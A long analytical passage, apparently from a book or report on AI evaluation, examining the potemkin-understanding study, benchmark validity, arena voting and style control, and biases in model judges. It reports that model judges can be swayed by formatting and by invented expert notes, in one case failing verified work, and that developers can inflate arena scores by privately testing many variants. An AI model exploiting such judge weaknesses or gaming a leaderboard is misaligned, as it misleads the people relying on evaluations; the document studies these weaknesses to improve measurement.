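In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked for the last word of the third line in a verse whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. A person who understood the scheme and knew that the words do not rhyme would be very unlikely to choose "soft".

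For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is on a different scale because random guessing would get half the classifications wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance performance. The models were therefore wrong about 28% of the time in classification, which is less often than in the other two tasks (40%), even though classification has the highest reported failure rate.

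The doubling has misled at least one careful reader. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and it halves all of them. But the researchers had not doubled the rates for generation and editing, so the post's figure of 20% for those tasks is too low. In another version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the rates for the seven models are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

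The results also differ greatly by subject. Averaging the seven models' rates and undoing the doubling gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models recognised most examples but usually failed to produce one, while with psychological biases they did the reverse. If they simply lacked the concepts, they should have done badly at both. The details of the tasks may better explain the difference. A prompt could ask for a game with a certain kind of equilibrium and also specify the exact probabilities with which a player should choose each action, so a model that had the concept of that equilibrium could still get the algebra wrong.

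One constraint in the paper's list seems impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game, in which the two players have the same options and payoffs, with no number repeated in the combined payoff table. But in a symmetric game, each payoff for one player is also a payoff for the other, so every number appears at least twice. This can have affected at most one of the nine game theory concepts, and the models may have read the instruction more loosely. Still, it shows that a model can fail because of how the task is set, rather than because it misunderstands the concept.

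The difficulty with the biases may lie in the labels. Whether the writer of a Reddit post is catastrophising is a matter of judgement, and a two-to-one vote among psychologists is weak evidence of the right answer. The models did much better at writing their own examples, where they could make the bias obvious.

Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that a definition alone is too little to serve as a keystone. A teacher might not trust a pupil who could state the quadratic formula until the pupil had also applied it a few times. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before being credited with the concept. This only modestly improved its performance on ten further questions, which supports their case because it suggests that a few more questions of the usual kind would not make the exam reliable. But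 answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would manage it only 35% of the time.

### Models that mark their own answers

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. They then showed each model its own text in a separate query and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

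The score, again twice the share of disagreements, averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The other seven were all below 10%, and o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, was below 2%.

The paper concludes that the models' concepts are incoherent, but this fits only two of the nine models well. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself less than 5% of the time, yet it misclassified 27% of the examples that others had written or collected. Either it misunderstood some concepts consistently, or its own examples were easier to judge. The two models that often contradicted themselves raise a problem for the theory, which defines an interpretation as giving every string a single verdict. If GPT-4o accepts a poem in one conversation and rejects it in the next, it has no interpretation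 in this sense, so there is no clear answer to whether its interpretation is correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues then used self-marking to look for potemkins without human labels. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Whenever a model answered correctly, they had it write five related questions and answer those too. They then gave each answer back to the model in a separate query and asked whether it was correct.

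In the paper's example, Claude correctly says that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then invents a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. Claude answers that the two are third cousins, but disagrees with this answer when it sees it again. The answer was right, and Claude's mistake was to reject it. Each brother is a great-grandfather of one of the two people, so the brothers' parents are their shared great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins.

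The researchers report a failure rate of 0.62 for this procedure and call it a lower bound. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer must have misunderstood the concept, either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when judging, if the answer was right, as in Claude's case. The procedure misses the mistake when a model approves its own wrong answer, so the true rate can only be higher than the measured one.

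This reasoning is sound for a simple rejection if every mistake about a question counts as a misunderstanding of the concept. But if only rejections counted, a model could score perfectly by approving everything, so the researchers also had it rewrite each answer to include a subtle error and then judge the altered version. They counted a verdict of "correct" on that version as a failure.

The lower-bound argument does not cover these altered answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly and approves all ten answers. It then rewrites each one, trying to insert an error, but four of the changes are harmless and leave the answer right. It correctly approves those four and rejects the other six. Four of its 20 verdicts differ from what the researchers expected, so its doubled failure rate is 0.4, even though its original answers and all its verdicts were right and it failed only at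 inserting errors. It is plausible that a model with a firm grasp of a concept should be able to write a wrong answer on request, but that is a different skill from getting the answer right. Spotting a deliberately subtle error is a third skill, and experts often miss such errors in their own fields.

The instructions could also produce rejections unrelated to the concept. The judge had to approve only completely correct answers, including their reasoning, but the answering model had to give its reasoning only if the question asked for it. A strict judge might reject a correct answer because it gave no reasoning.

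The procedure misses mistakes that a model makes consistently and counts some failures that are not conceptual. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the figure of 0.62 is not a lower bound on misunderstanding. Still, these models' judgements of their own work differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time (half of 0.62), which is a good reason not to rely on a model of that generation to check itself.

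### Would people have done better?

Under the theory, people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this by giving people the same tasks. Instead, they present selected mistakes by the models that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. The critic on LessWrong objects that students memorise definitions for exams all the time without being able to apply them, and that other people can give good examples of a concept they cannot define. The critic guesses that people would still do better than the models, but regrets that nobody measured this.

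Collins, the sociologist who answered questions as a gravitational-wave physicist, convinced specialists with his explanations, although he could not do a calculation. Mancoridis and colleagues could fairly reply that he understood the concepts and lacked only the mathematics. But they do not make the same allowance for models in their tasks. When a model defines a mixed-strategy equilibrium correctly and then gets the numbers wrong, they count that as a potemkin.

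The argument's claims about people also need more evidence than a few examples. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Both failed in similar ways when changing one word also changed the right answer. If people's errors can depend on a single word, their misunderstandings may be less regular than the keystone theory assumes. The study tested reasoning rather than the definition of concepts, so it weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it.

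*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who treat cognitive abilities as all or nothing, and who conclude from failures on particular tasks that a model lacks an ability altogether. The definition of a potemkin also treats understanding this way, because it counts a model as not understanding a concept if the model misinterprets a single string. By that standard, a poet who once accepted a line of eight syllables would not understand haiku. The measured rates are more useful to an evaluator, who would want to know how much a model understands. A model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has some grasp of the concepts, though less than its own definitions of them suggest.

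The models are also old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, found that the median paper tests a model almost a generation behind the best one available at the time. By December 2026, the newest of the seven that Mancoridis and colleagues tested on definitions was almost two years old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their tests on 2026 models, so the failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

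Two studies from late 2026 examined related gaps with better controls. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, groups questions that need the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it, from level A1 to A3. On these matched questions, none of the eight models did better at A3 than at A2. Among the three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37% of all failures at A1 to 77% at A3, while failures of knowledge fell from 42% to 14%.

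The *KLEAR* researchers then gave the models the knowledge they needed. Seven of the eight answered between 83% and 100% of the A2 questions correctly, but accuracy at A3 ranged from 63% to 94%. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised A3 scores by a further 3 to 15 points. Adding the knowledge and the instructions separately, a method close to Pfungst's, let the researchers see how many errors came from missing knowledge and how many from not using it. Their results confirm that models can have knowledge and fail to apply it, though people too find questions harder when they require more application.

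*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. An explicit question might be whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed bag are mouldy, and an applied one whether she will pay for them. The gap between the two was large on one benchmark but varied with the model and the type of reasoning. Worked examples or further training recovered some of the lost accuracy. Where examples in the prompt were enough, the model must already have had much of what it needed, so a test without them had measured its usual behaviour and underestimated its ability.

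### Checking whether a benchmark measures what it names

The potemkin experiments test whether one kind of right answer can stand for a broader ability. Anyone who publishes a benchmark for "reasoning" or "medical knowledge" similarly assumes that right answers on it indicate that ability. Andrew Bean, who led the medical trial, also worked on *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a large review of how researchers justify this assumption. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 specialists read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

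The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability it measured, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed. About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or vague. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was real or due to chance. Just over half presented any evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared models with people. Like most of the papers reviewed, the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline.

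The review uses the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of an exam that can be fair to people but misleading about models. The AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same problems with awkward numbers. The review recommends that researchers choose questions that represent the whole range of a task, instead of using whatever exam is available, and that they test any incidental skill separately. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks by getting the format wrong. In the potemkin tasks, a separate test of algebra or rhyme would have shown how many failures were conceptual.

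The review has limits. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also examined what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a paper can define its terms carefully and still have a poor test. Detecting that requires looking at the scores.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes such a check, based on 1955 work by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A nomological network is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and particular tasks. In research on human intelligence, for instance, people who reason well tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben treats emotional intelligence, by contrast, as independent of reasoning. He wants researchers to draw up the network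 before they write any questions.

They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check it in several ways. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should give similar scores. If an employer uses the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the score should predict how well models do that. The researchers would next combine the narrow scores into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities across many models. The reasoning score should correlate with scores for working memory, which psychologists call convergent validity, but not with scores for emotional intelligence, which they call discriminant validity.

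When the correlations differ from what the network predicts, either the benchmark or the network may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. But his starting network describes people, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in models. He accepts that researchers may have to revise the network, but thinks it is a sensible starting point because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

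Clever Hans shows why the correlations need careful interpretation. He did well at arithmetic, reading and telling the time, so an investigator who looked only for abilities that go together would have found an impressive pattern, but all of it came from one cue that worked for every subject. A check for discriminant validity might have caught this, because Hans would have done equally well on any question that his questioner could answer. Freiesleben considers the psychologist Denny Borsboom's rival view that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. He rejects it for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for an ability to exist inside one. Pfungst learned a lot about Hans without settling that question, by changing a possible cause and observing how the answers changed.

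In language models, size can mislead observers as Hans's cue did. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two benchmarks rise together. Suppose that, across many models, mathematics scores correlate at 0.9 with logic scores and at 0.7 with etiquette scores, and that size correlates at 0.8 with all three. Both pairs look closely related. To remove the influence of size, the standard formula subtracts the product of its two correlations (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) from each pair's correlation and here divides the result by 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. This gives (0.9 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.72, for mathematics and logic, but (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, for mathematics and etiquette, so only the first pair has much in common beyond size.

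Removing the effect of size altogether would go too far, because larger models may really be better at mathematics. Kearns therefore builds a two-step statistical model in which size influences a few underlying abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the benchmark scores. He compares it with an approach from psychology and one from computer science. The psychological approach leaves out size, so the main "ability" it finds is largely a stand-in for size. The computer science approach predicts scores from size or from other scores, but ignores measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, Kearns's model fitted the data better than the psychological approach and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer science one. The second result matters more, because competence includes tasks that nobody has yet set.

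The potemkin measures allow a rough test of the same kind. If self-contradiction and the supposed lower bound both reflect a weak grasp of concepts, models that score badly on one should score badly on the other. Across the nine models, the correlation is about −0.5, so the models that contradicted themselves most tended to do better on the second measure. The LessWrong critic noticed part of this pattern but could not explain it: the models built for reasoning were more consistent than their predecessors but had similar or worse failure rates. The altered answers may be the reason, since only the second measure requires a model to insert and detect subtle errors.

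Across the seven models that took both tests, the supposed lower bound has a correlation of about 0.56 with classification errors, which is the direction Mancoridis and colleagues would expect. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models. Running the procedures on a hundred models would be cheap and would show whether they measure the same thing. To find out whether what they measure is peculiar to models, researchers would have to give the tasks to people and see how often those who can define a concept, such as a Nash equilibrium or a slant rhyme, also fail to use it.

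## Popular votes on chatbot answers: how far presentation decides the ranking

A benchmark's creators write its questions and decide which answers are right, but an arena leaves both jobs to its users. A visitor types in a question, two anonymous AI models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models they were. An arena can rank more than a hundred models this way, on questions that people actually ask. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which puts them in much the same position as Goldman's novice listening to two experts. They may judge the answers by how they look.

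### From votes to ratings

Arenas turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The operators choose the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. They usually report these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The ratings of two models can be compared even if voters never compared the models directly, as long as the models are linked through other opponents.

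If voters respond to presentation, a model that formats its answers heavily may owe part of its rating to that. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. It adds a term to the formula for each feature of style:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …))

Here d₁ is the difference between the two answers on the first feature, such as the number of bold phrases, measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical size of such a difference. g₁ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and the operators estimate it and the strengths together from the votes.

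Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text. In the French votes described below, that much extra bold text is associated with 19% better odds of winning. A's odds are then 1.19 to 1, which is a 54% chance of winning (1.19/2.19). A lead of 30 rating points would give it the same chance. If A always used that much more bold text than its opponents, style control would lower its rating by about 30 points relative to theirs.

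In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced this adjustment for Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% better odds of winning the vote, while headings, lists and bold text each added only 2% or 3%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the figure for lists rose to about 12%, because long answers tend to contain more lists. With both length and formatting in the formula, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

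Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, later added emoji and tone to its analysis. Another language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Their loss to very negative answers was narrow, and perhaps happened because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

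### The French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, September 2026) is the most detailed study of presentation in an arena. It uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital office launched in October 2024. Zilinskas works at Compar:IA. The data contain 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, and the main analyses cover 116 models.

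Some users kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers reconstructed the text each voter had seen at the time. They then measured its formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they preferred to count the different words in every 50-word stretch of an answer, divide each count by 50, and average the results. Unlike the same ratio calculated over the whole answer, this average does not automatically fall as the text gets longer.

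The table shows how much the odds of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. The first column covers each formatting feature by itself, the second includes all five together, and the third adds length and the language measures.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
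| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column is based on slightly fewer votes and limits the influence of extreme cases. The figures for code blocks in the second column and lists in the third are not statistically significant.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together. A long answer tends to have headings, lists and bold text, so we can't tell from the votes which of them the voter liked. The results for bold text and variety of vocabulary were the most robust to changes in the analysis. Readability made little difference. Length mattered far more among short answers, where an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% better odds, than among long ones, where it was associated with 6.3%.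 This suggests that voters mainly dislike answers too short to be useful, and it fits a preference for completeness at least as well as a preference for length.

Bold text was much more weakly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the roughly 89% of votes cast after a single question, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% better odds of winning, compared with 7.4% when the user had asked two or more questions. In the earlier example, the chance of beating an equally strong model falls from about 57% to 52%. The association between varied vocabulary and winning was nearly the same in short and long conversations.

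One explanation is that a second question gives the voter better evidence, such as whether the model follows a correction. Formatting would then matter most to voters who have seen least. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different problems or been more careful readers from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same drop after controlling for subject matter, which rules out subject matter as the cause but not other differences between the two groups.

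Adjusting for formatting changed the overall order little. The old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985 and favoured different models in only 5.3% of the pairings that users had voted on. But many models have similar ratings, so a modest change in rating can move a model many places. With all the features in the formula, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

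Compar:IA applies its own style control to the public ranking by default, and turning it off can reverse the order of two models. On July 27, 2026, the same votes put GPT-5.3 in 1st place and Mistral Medium in 28th with the control on, but GPT-5.3 in 47th and Mistral Medium in 2nd with it off.

### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

Anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the stronger model will find the adjusted order more plausible, but that belief comes from other evaluations. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. If style control removes a distortion, the adjusted rankings should agree with the benchmarks more closely than the raw rankings do. The table gives the correlations.

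| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
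| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement slightly in all seven comparisons. None of these drops is statistically significant, and the seven results are not independent because many of the same models appear in several rows. So the table does not show that style control makes a ranking worse, but it is evidence against a large improvement. For the Epoch index, which has the most models, the plausible change in the correlation ranges from −0.08 to +0.05. That comparison leaves out the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because neither was among the matched models.

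*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from a smaller arena, where people compared ten chatbots that AI agents had trained from one base model. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Yet controlling for style barely changed the correlation between the chatbots' ratings and their benchmark results, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after.

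Huang and colleagues also included a version of the base model trained by NVIDIA. In a later round, voters preferred NVIDIA's version in 39 of 65 direct comparisons with one of the leading agent-trained chatbots, and preferred the chatbot in 18. With style control, the two had almost the same rating. Both results can be right, because the adjusted rating estimates how people would vote if the answers had the same style. But voters never saw such answers, and a company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care more about the 39 wins.

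The link between presentation and winning has two possible explanations. Style may mislead voters, as Fox's delivery may have misled his audience. If so, models that use a lot of bold text are ranked too high, and style control is right to correct for it. Alternatively, better models may also present their answers better, because choosing which points to emphasise requires understanding the question. In that case bold text is a sign of a good answer, and style control penalises the better models.

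The votes alone can't show which reading is right. Models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but that would be expected under either reading. The formula includes a separate strength for each model, so the estimate for bold text does not simply reflect better models using more bold. However, the same model may use more bold in answers that have more content. The benchmark comparison is some evidence for the second reading, because removing a large distortion should have improved the agreement.

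Formatting may also help the reader directly. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies that found headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average. If bold text makes an answer easier to use, a voter can be right to prefer that answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the preference that the model knows more.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would show the same answer to some voters with bold text and to others without it. If the bold version won more votes, the formatting itself would be responsible; if the advantage disappeared, bold text had mostly been accompanying better content. Repeating the test in longer conversations would show whether formatting really matters less there. To find out whether formatting misleads voters, researchers would also need to test whether bold text helps answers known to be wrong as much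 as those known to be right. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such trials, and they advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side in the meantime.

### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled what the answers contained. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Some were correct, while others contained factual errors or the language mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The researchers checked the answers by hand and corrected any that GPT-4 had not written as specified.

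They then recruited 377 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to compare the versions two at a time. A second group of 20 people compared a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, but their qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not knowledge of the subjects. GPT-4 and Claude 1 judged the pairs as well. The ratings are on the same scale as before, and 1000 is the starting point:

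| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, long, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, while the graduates rated them 137 points below. Doubling the length of a correct answer raised its rating by similar amounts in both groups, 121 points among the crowd workers and 133 among the graduates. Removing every major error from a long answer raised its rating by only 66 points among the crowd workers, compared with 270 among the graduates.

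The major errors were easy to spot. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Probably few people found this convincing. Some crowd workers probably did not read the answers closely, although they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The ratings from their votes all lie fairly near 1000, as they would if many of the votes were careless. So the experiment shows that a long wrong answer can beat a short right one in a crowd vote, but it is weaker evidence that the wrong answer persuaded anybody.

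The two groups' results also differ in precision. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the graduates' 200 comparisons, so the ratings based on the graduates' choices could easily be off by dozens of points. A 50-word answer also contains less information than a 100-word one, so preferring the longer of two correct answers is not necessarily a bias.

Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but the workers still could not tell the answers apart. For accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Asking specifically about accuracy apparently does not make people check facts if they don't already do so when choosing the better answer.

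In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that people evaluating chatbot answers over three rounds relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The researchers also changed the scoring method between rounds, so the density of the tasks may not be the only cause.

### Laypeople and physicians

Neither of Wu and Aji's groups had specialist knowledge. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, compared ten laypeople with five physicians. They took 30 questions that people had posted to a medical forum on Reddit and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer each one. They asked for plain text without lists or other formatting, so bold text and headings should have played no part. Nobody who rated the answers knew which model had written them. These are some of the average ratings, out of 5:

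| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The laypeople rated the models almost equally trustworthy, with averages within 0.15 of each other, but they found ChatGPT's answers the most useful as a guide to action and the hardest to understand. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians distinguished between the models and the laypeople barely did is therefore right only for trustworthiness. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones that physicians considered more accurate were harder for laypeople to follow, with a correlation of −0.37.

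The laypeople failed to use these differences to judge which model to trust. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, but for ChatGPT and Claude there was almost no relationship. A patient relying only on her own sense of trust would have had little reason to pick the model that the physicians thought best.

The study is limited by its small panel of five physicians, who agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores. They didn't ask the laypeople to rate accuracy or the physicians to rate trustworthiness, so some of the contrast between the two groups may come from the questionnaire.

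### Language models as judges

Votes take time to collect, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Model judges can predict human votes well. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the two chat benchmarks that most closely matched people's ratings both use model judges. Their correlations with those ratings were 0.95 and 0.85, compared with only 0.10 for scores on a mathematics competition.

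Agreement between model judges and human voters does not show that the preferred answers are more accurate. Goldman's point about dependent experts applies here, because a second opinion adds nothing if it repeats the first one's mistakes. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on model judges, describes how they tend to prefer answers that are long, well formatted and authoritative-looking. Some of the same features seem to attract human voters.

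In Wu and Aji's table, GPT-4 was much better than the crowd at noticing errors, and it rated long correct answers far above long answers with several errors. But it rated correct answers with grammar mistakes 90 points below fluent answers with major factual errors, and it preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones. Unlike the crowd, GPT-4 improved when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately. It then rated the ungrammatical correct answers 224 points above the fluent wrong ones. It had been able to detect the errors but had given them too little weight in its overall verdict.

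Researchers have already run the kind of experiment on model judges that arenas still need. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A after the researchers put parts of it in bold or into a list without changing its content. These are selected examples, so they show that formatting can reverse a verdict but not how often it does. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a similar test for references, in which researchers add a fake citation to the weaker of two answers and check whether the judge changes its verdict. An unbiased judge would not.

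Labels can have the same effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges pairs of answers with invented notes about who had written them, then swapped the notes. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when the notes attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source than when the notes were swapped. Some judges responded even more strongly to notes about education or date, and one of these favoured "educated" authors by 74 points on creative writing. Notes about the author's gender or ethnicity made little difference.

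If the notes had been true, expert authorship would have been some evidence of a better answer, especially where the judge could not check the facts. But anyone can add such a note, and GPT-4o never mentioned it when explaining its choice, so reading its explanations would not have revealed any bias. Marioriyad and colleagues used only 100 pairs for each kind of question, and all six judges were older models by 2026.

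An AI judge can defer to a supposed expert even after checking the work itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) tested judges that could inspect the results of another AI system's work. In one example, the task was to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but it deferred to a false note from an "expert" reviewer and marked the work as failed. Without the note, it passed the same work with a score of 0.99.

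References do not always make a model more likely to accept a claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and gave them to seven models. The models assessed single claims rather than choosing between answers. Invented citations made all seven less accurate about true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, three models became less accurate and three more accurate. The three that improved may have treated a doubtful citation as a reason for suspicion. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference, which also fits poorly with the idea that models simply defer to authority.

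Model judges prefer their own answers, a bias that human voters cannot share. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting the answers in another style reduced this preference but did not remove it. Style therefore seems to explain part of the preference, and the rest may come from the content. For instance, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading would tend to approve them.

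### The dispute over private testing

The discussion so far assumes that the votes an arena publishes are a fair sample of the votes it collects, which critics of Chatbot Arena disputed in 2025. According to Arena's reply, they claimed that large developers got preferential treatment in testing unreleased models, and that such testing could raise a model's score by 100 points or more.

A developer can test many variants in private and release only the one with the best score. Even if all the variants are equally good, some will score too high by luck. If each score has a typical error of 5 points, the best score among 50 equally good variants will be about 11 points too high on average.

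Arena's own estimate was also about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena replied that the figure of 100 came from a simulation in which the critics had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. It also said, correctly, that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in. After another 3,000 votes on the released model, the expected advantage would be about half as large.

Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It said large companies submitted more because they built more models. It also rejected the critics' estimate that open models made up 8.8% of those on the site, saying that the share was 40.9% and that the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena nevertheless promised some changes. If a developer had tested more than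 ten variants at once, the released model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

New votes correct for luck, but not for a real difference in what voters like. If a developer tests 50 variants and voters prefer a more cheerful one, that variant will keep its advantage however many people vote. Arena's own analysis of tone casts doubt on its claim that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. When Arena adjusted for style, tone and emoji, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped noticeably. Arena's analysis can't rule out that cheerful answers are also better in other ways, just as the French study can't rule this out for answers with bold text.

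The critics had also reported a 112% gain in performance from training a model on data from the arena. Arena objected that the experiment used no human votes, only a model judge and a fixed set of 500 questions called Arena-Hard. The objection is fair, but Arena-Hard has some relevance to human votes, since a later version of it had a correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings in Huang and colleagues' study. That correlation comes from ten chatbots, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically to score well with the judge.

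## Training on approval: answers that convince more without being more correct

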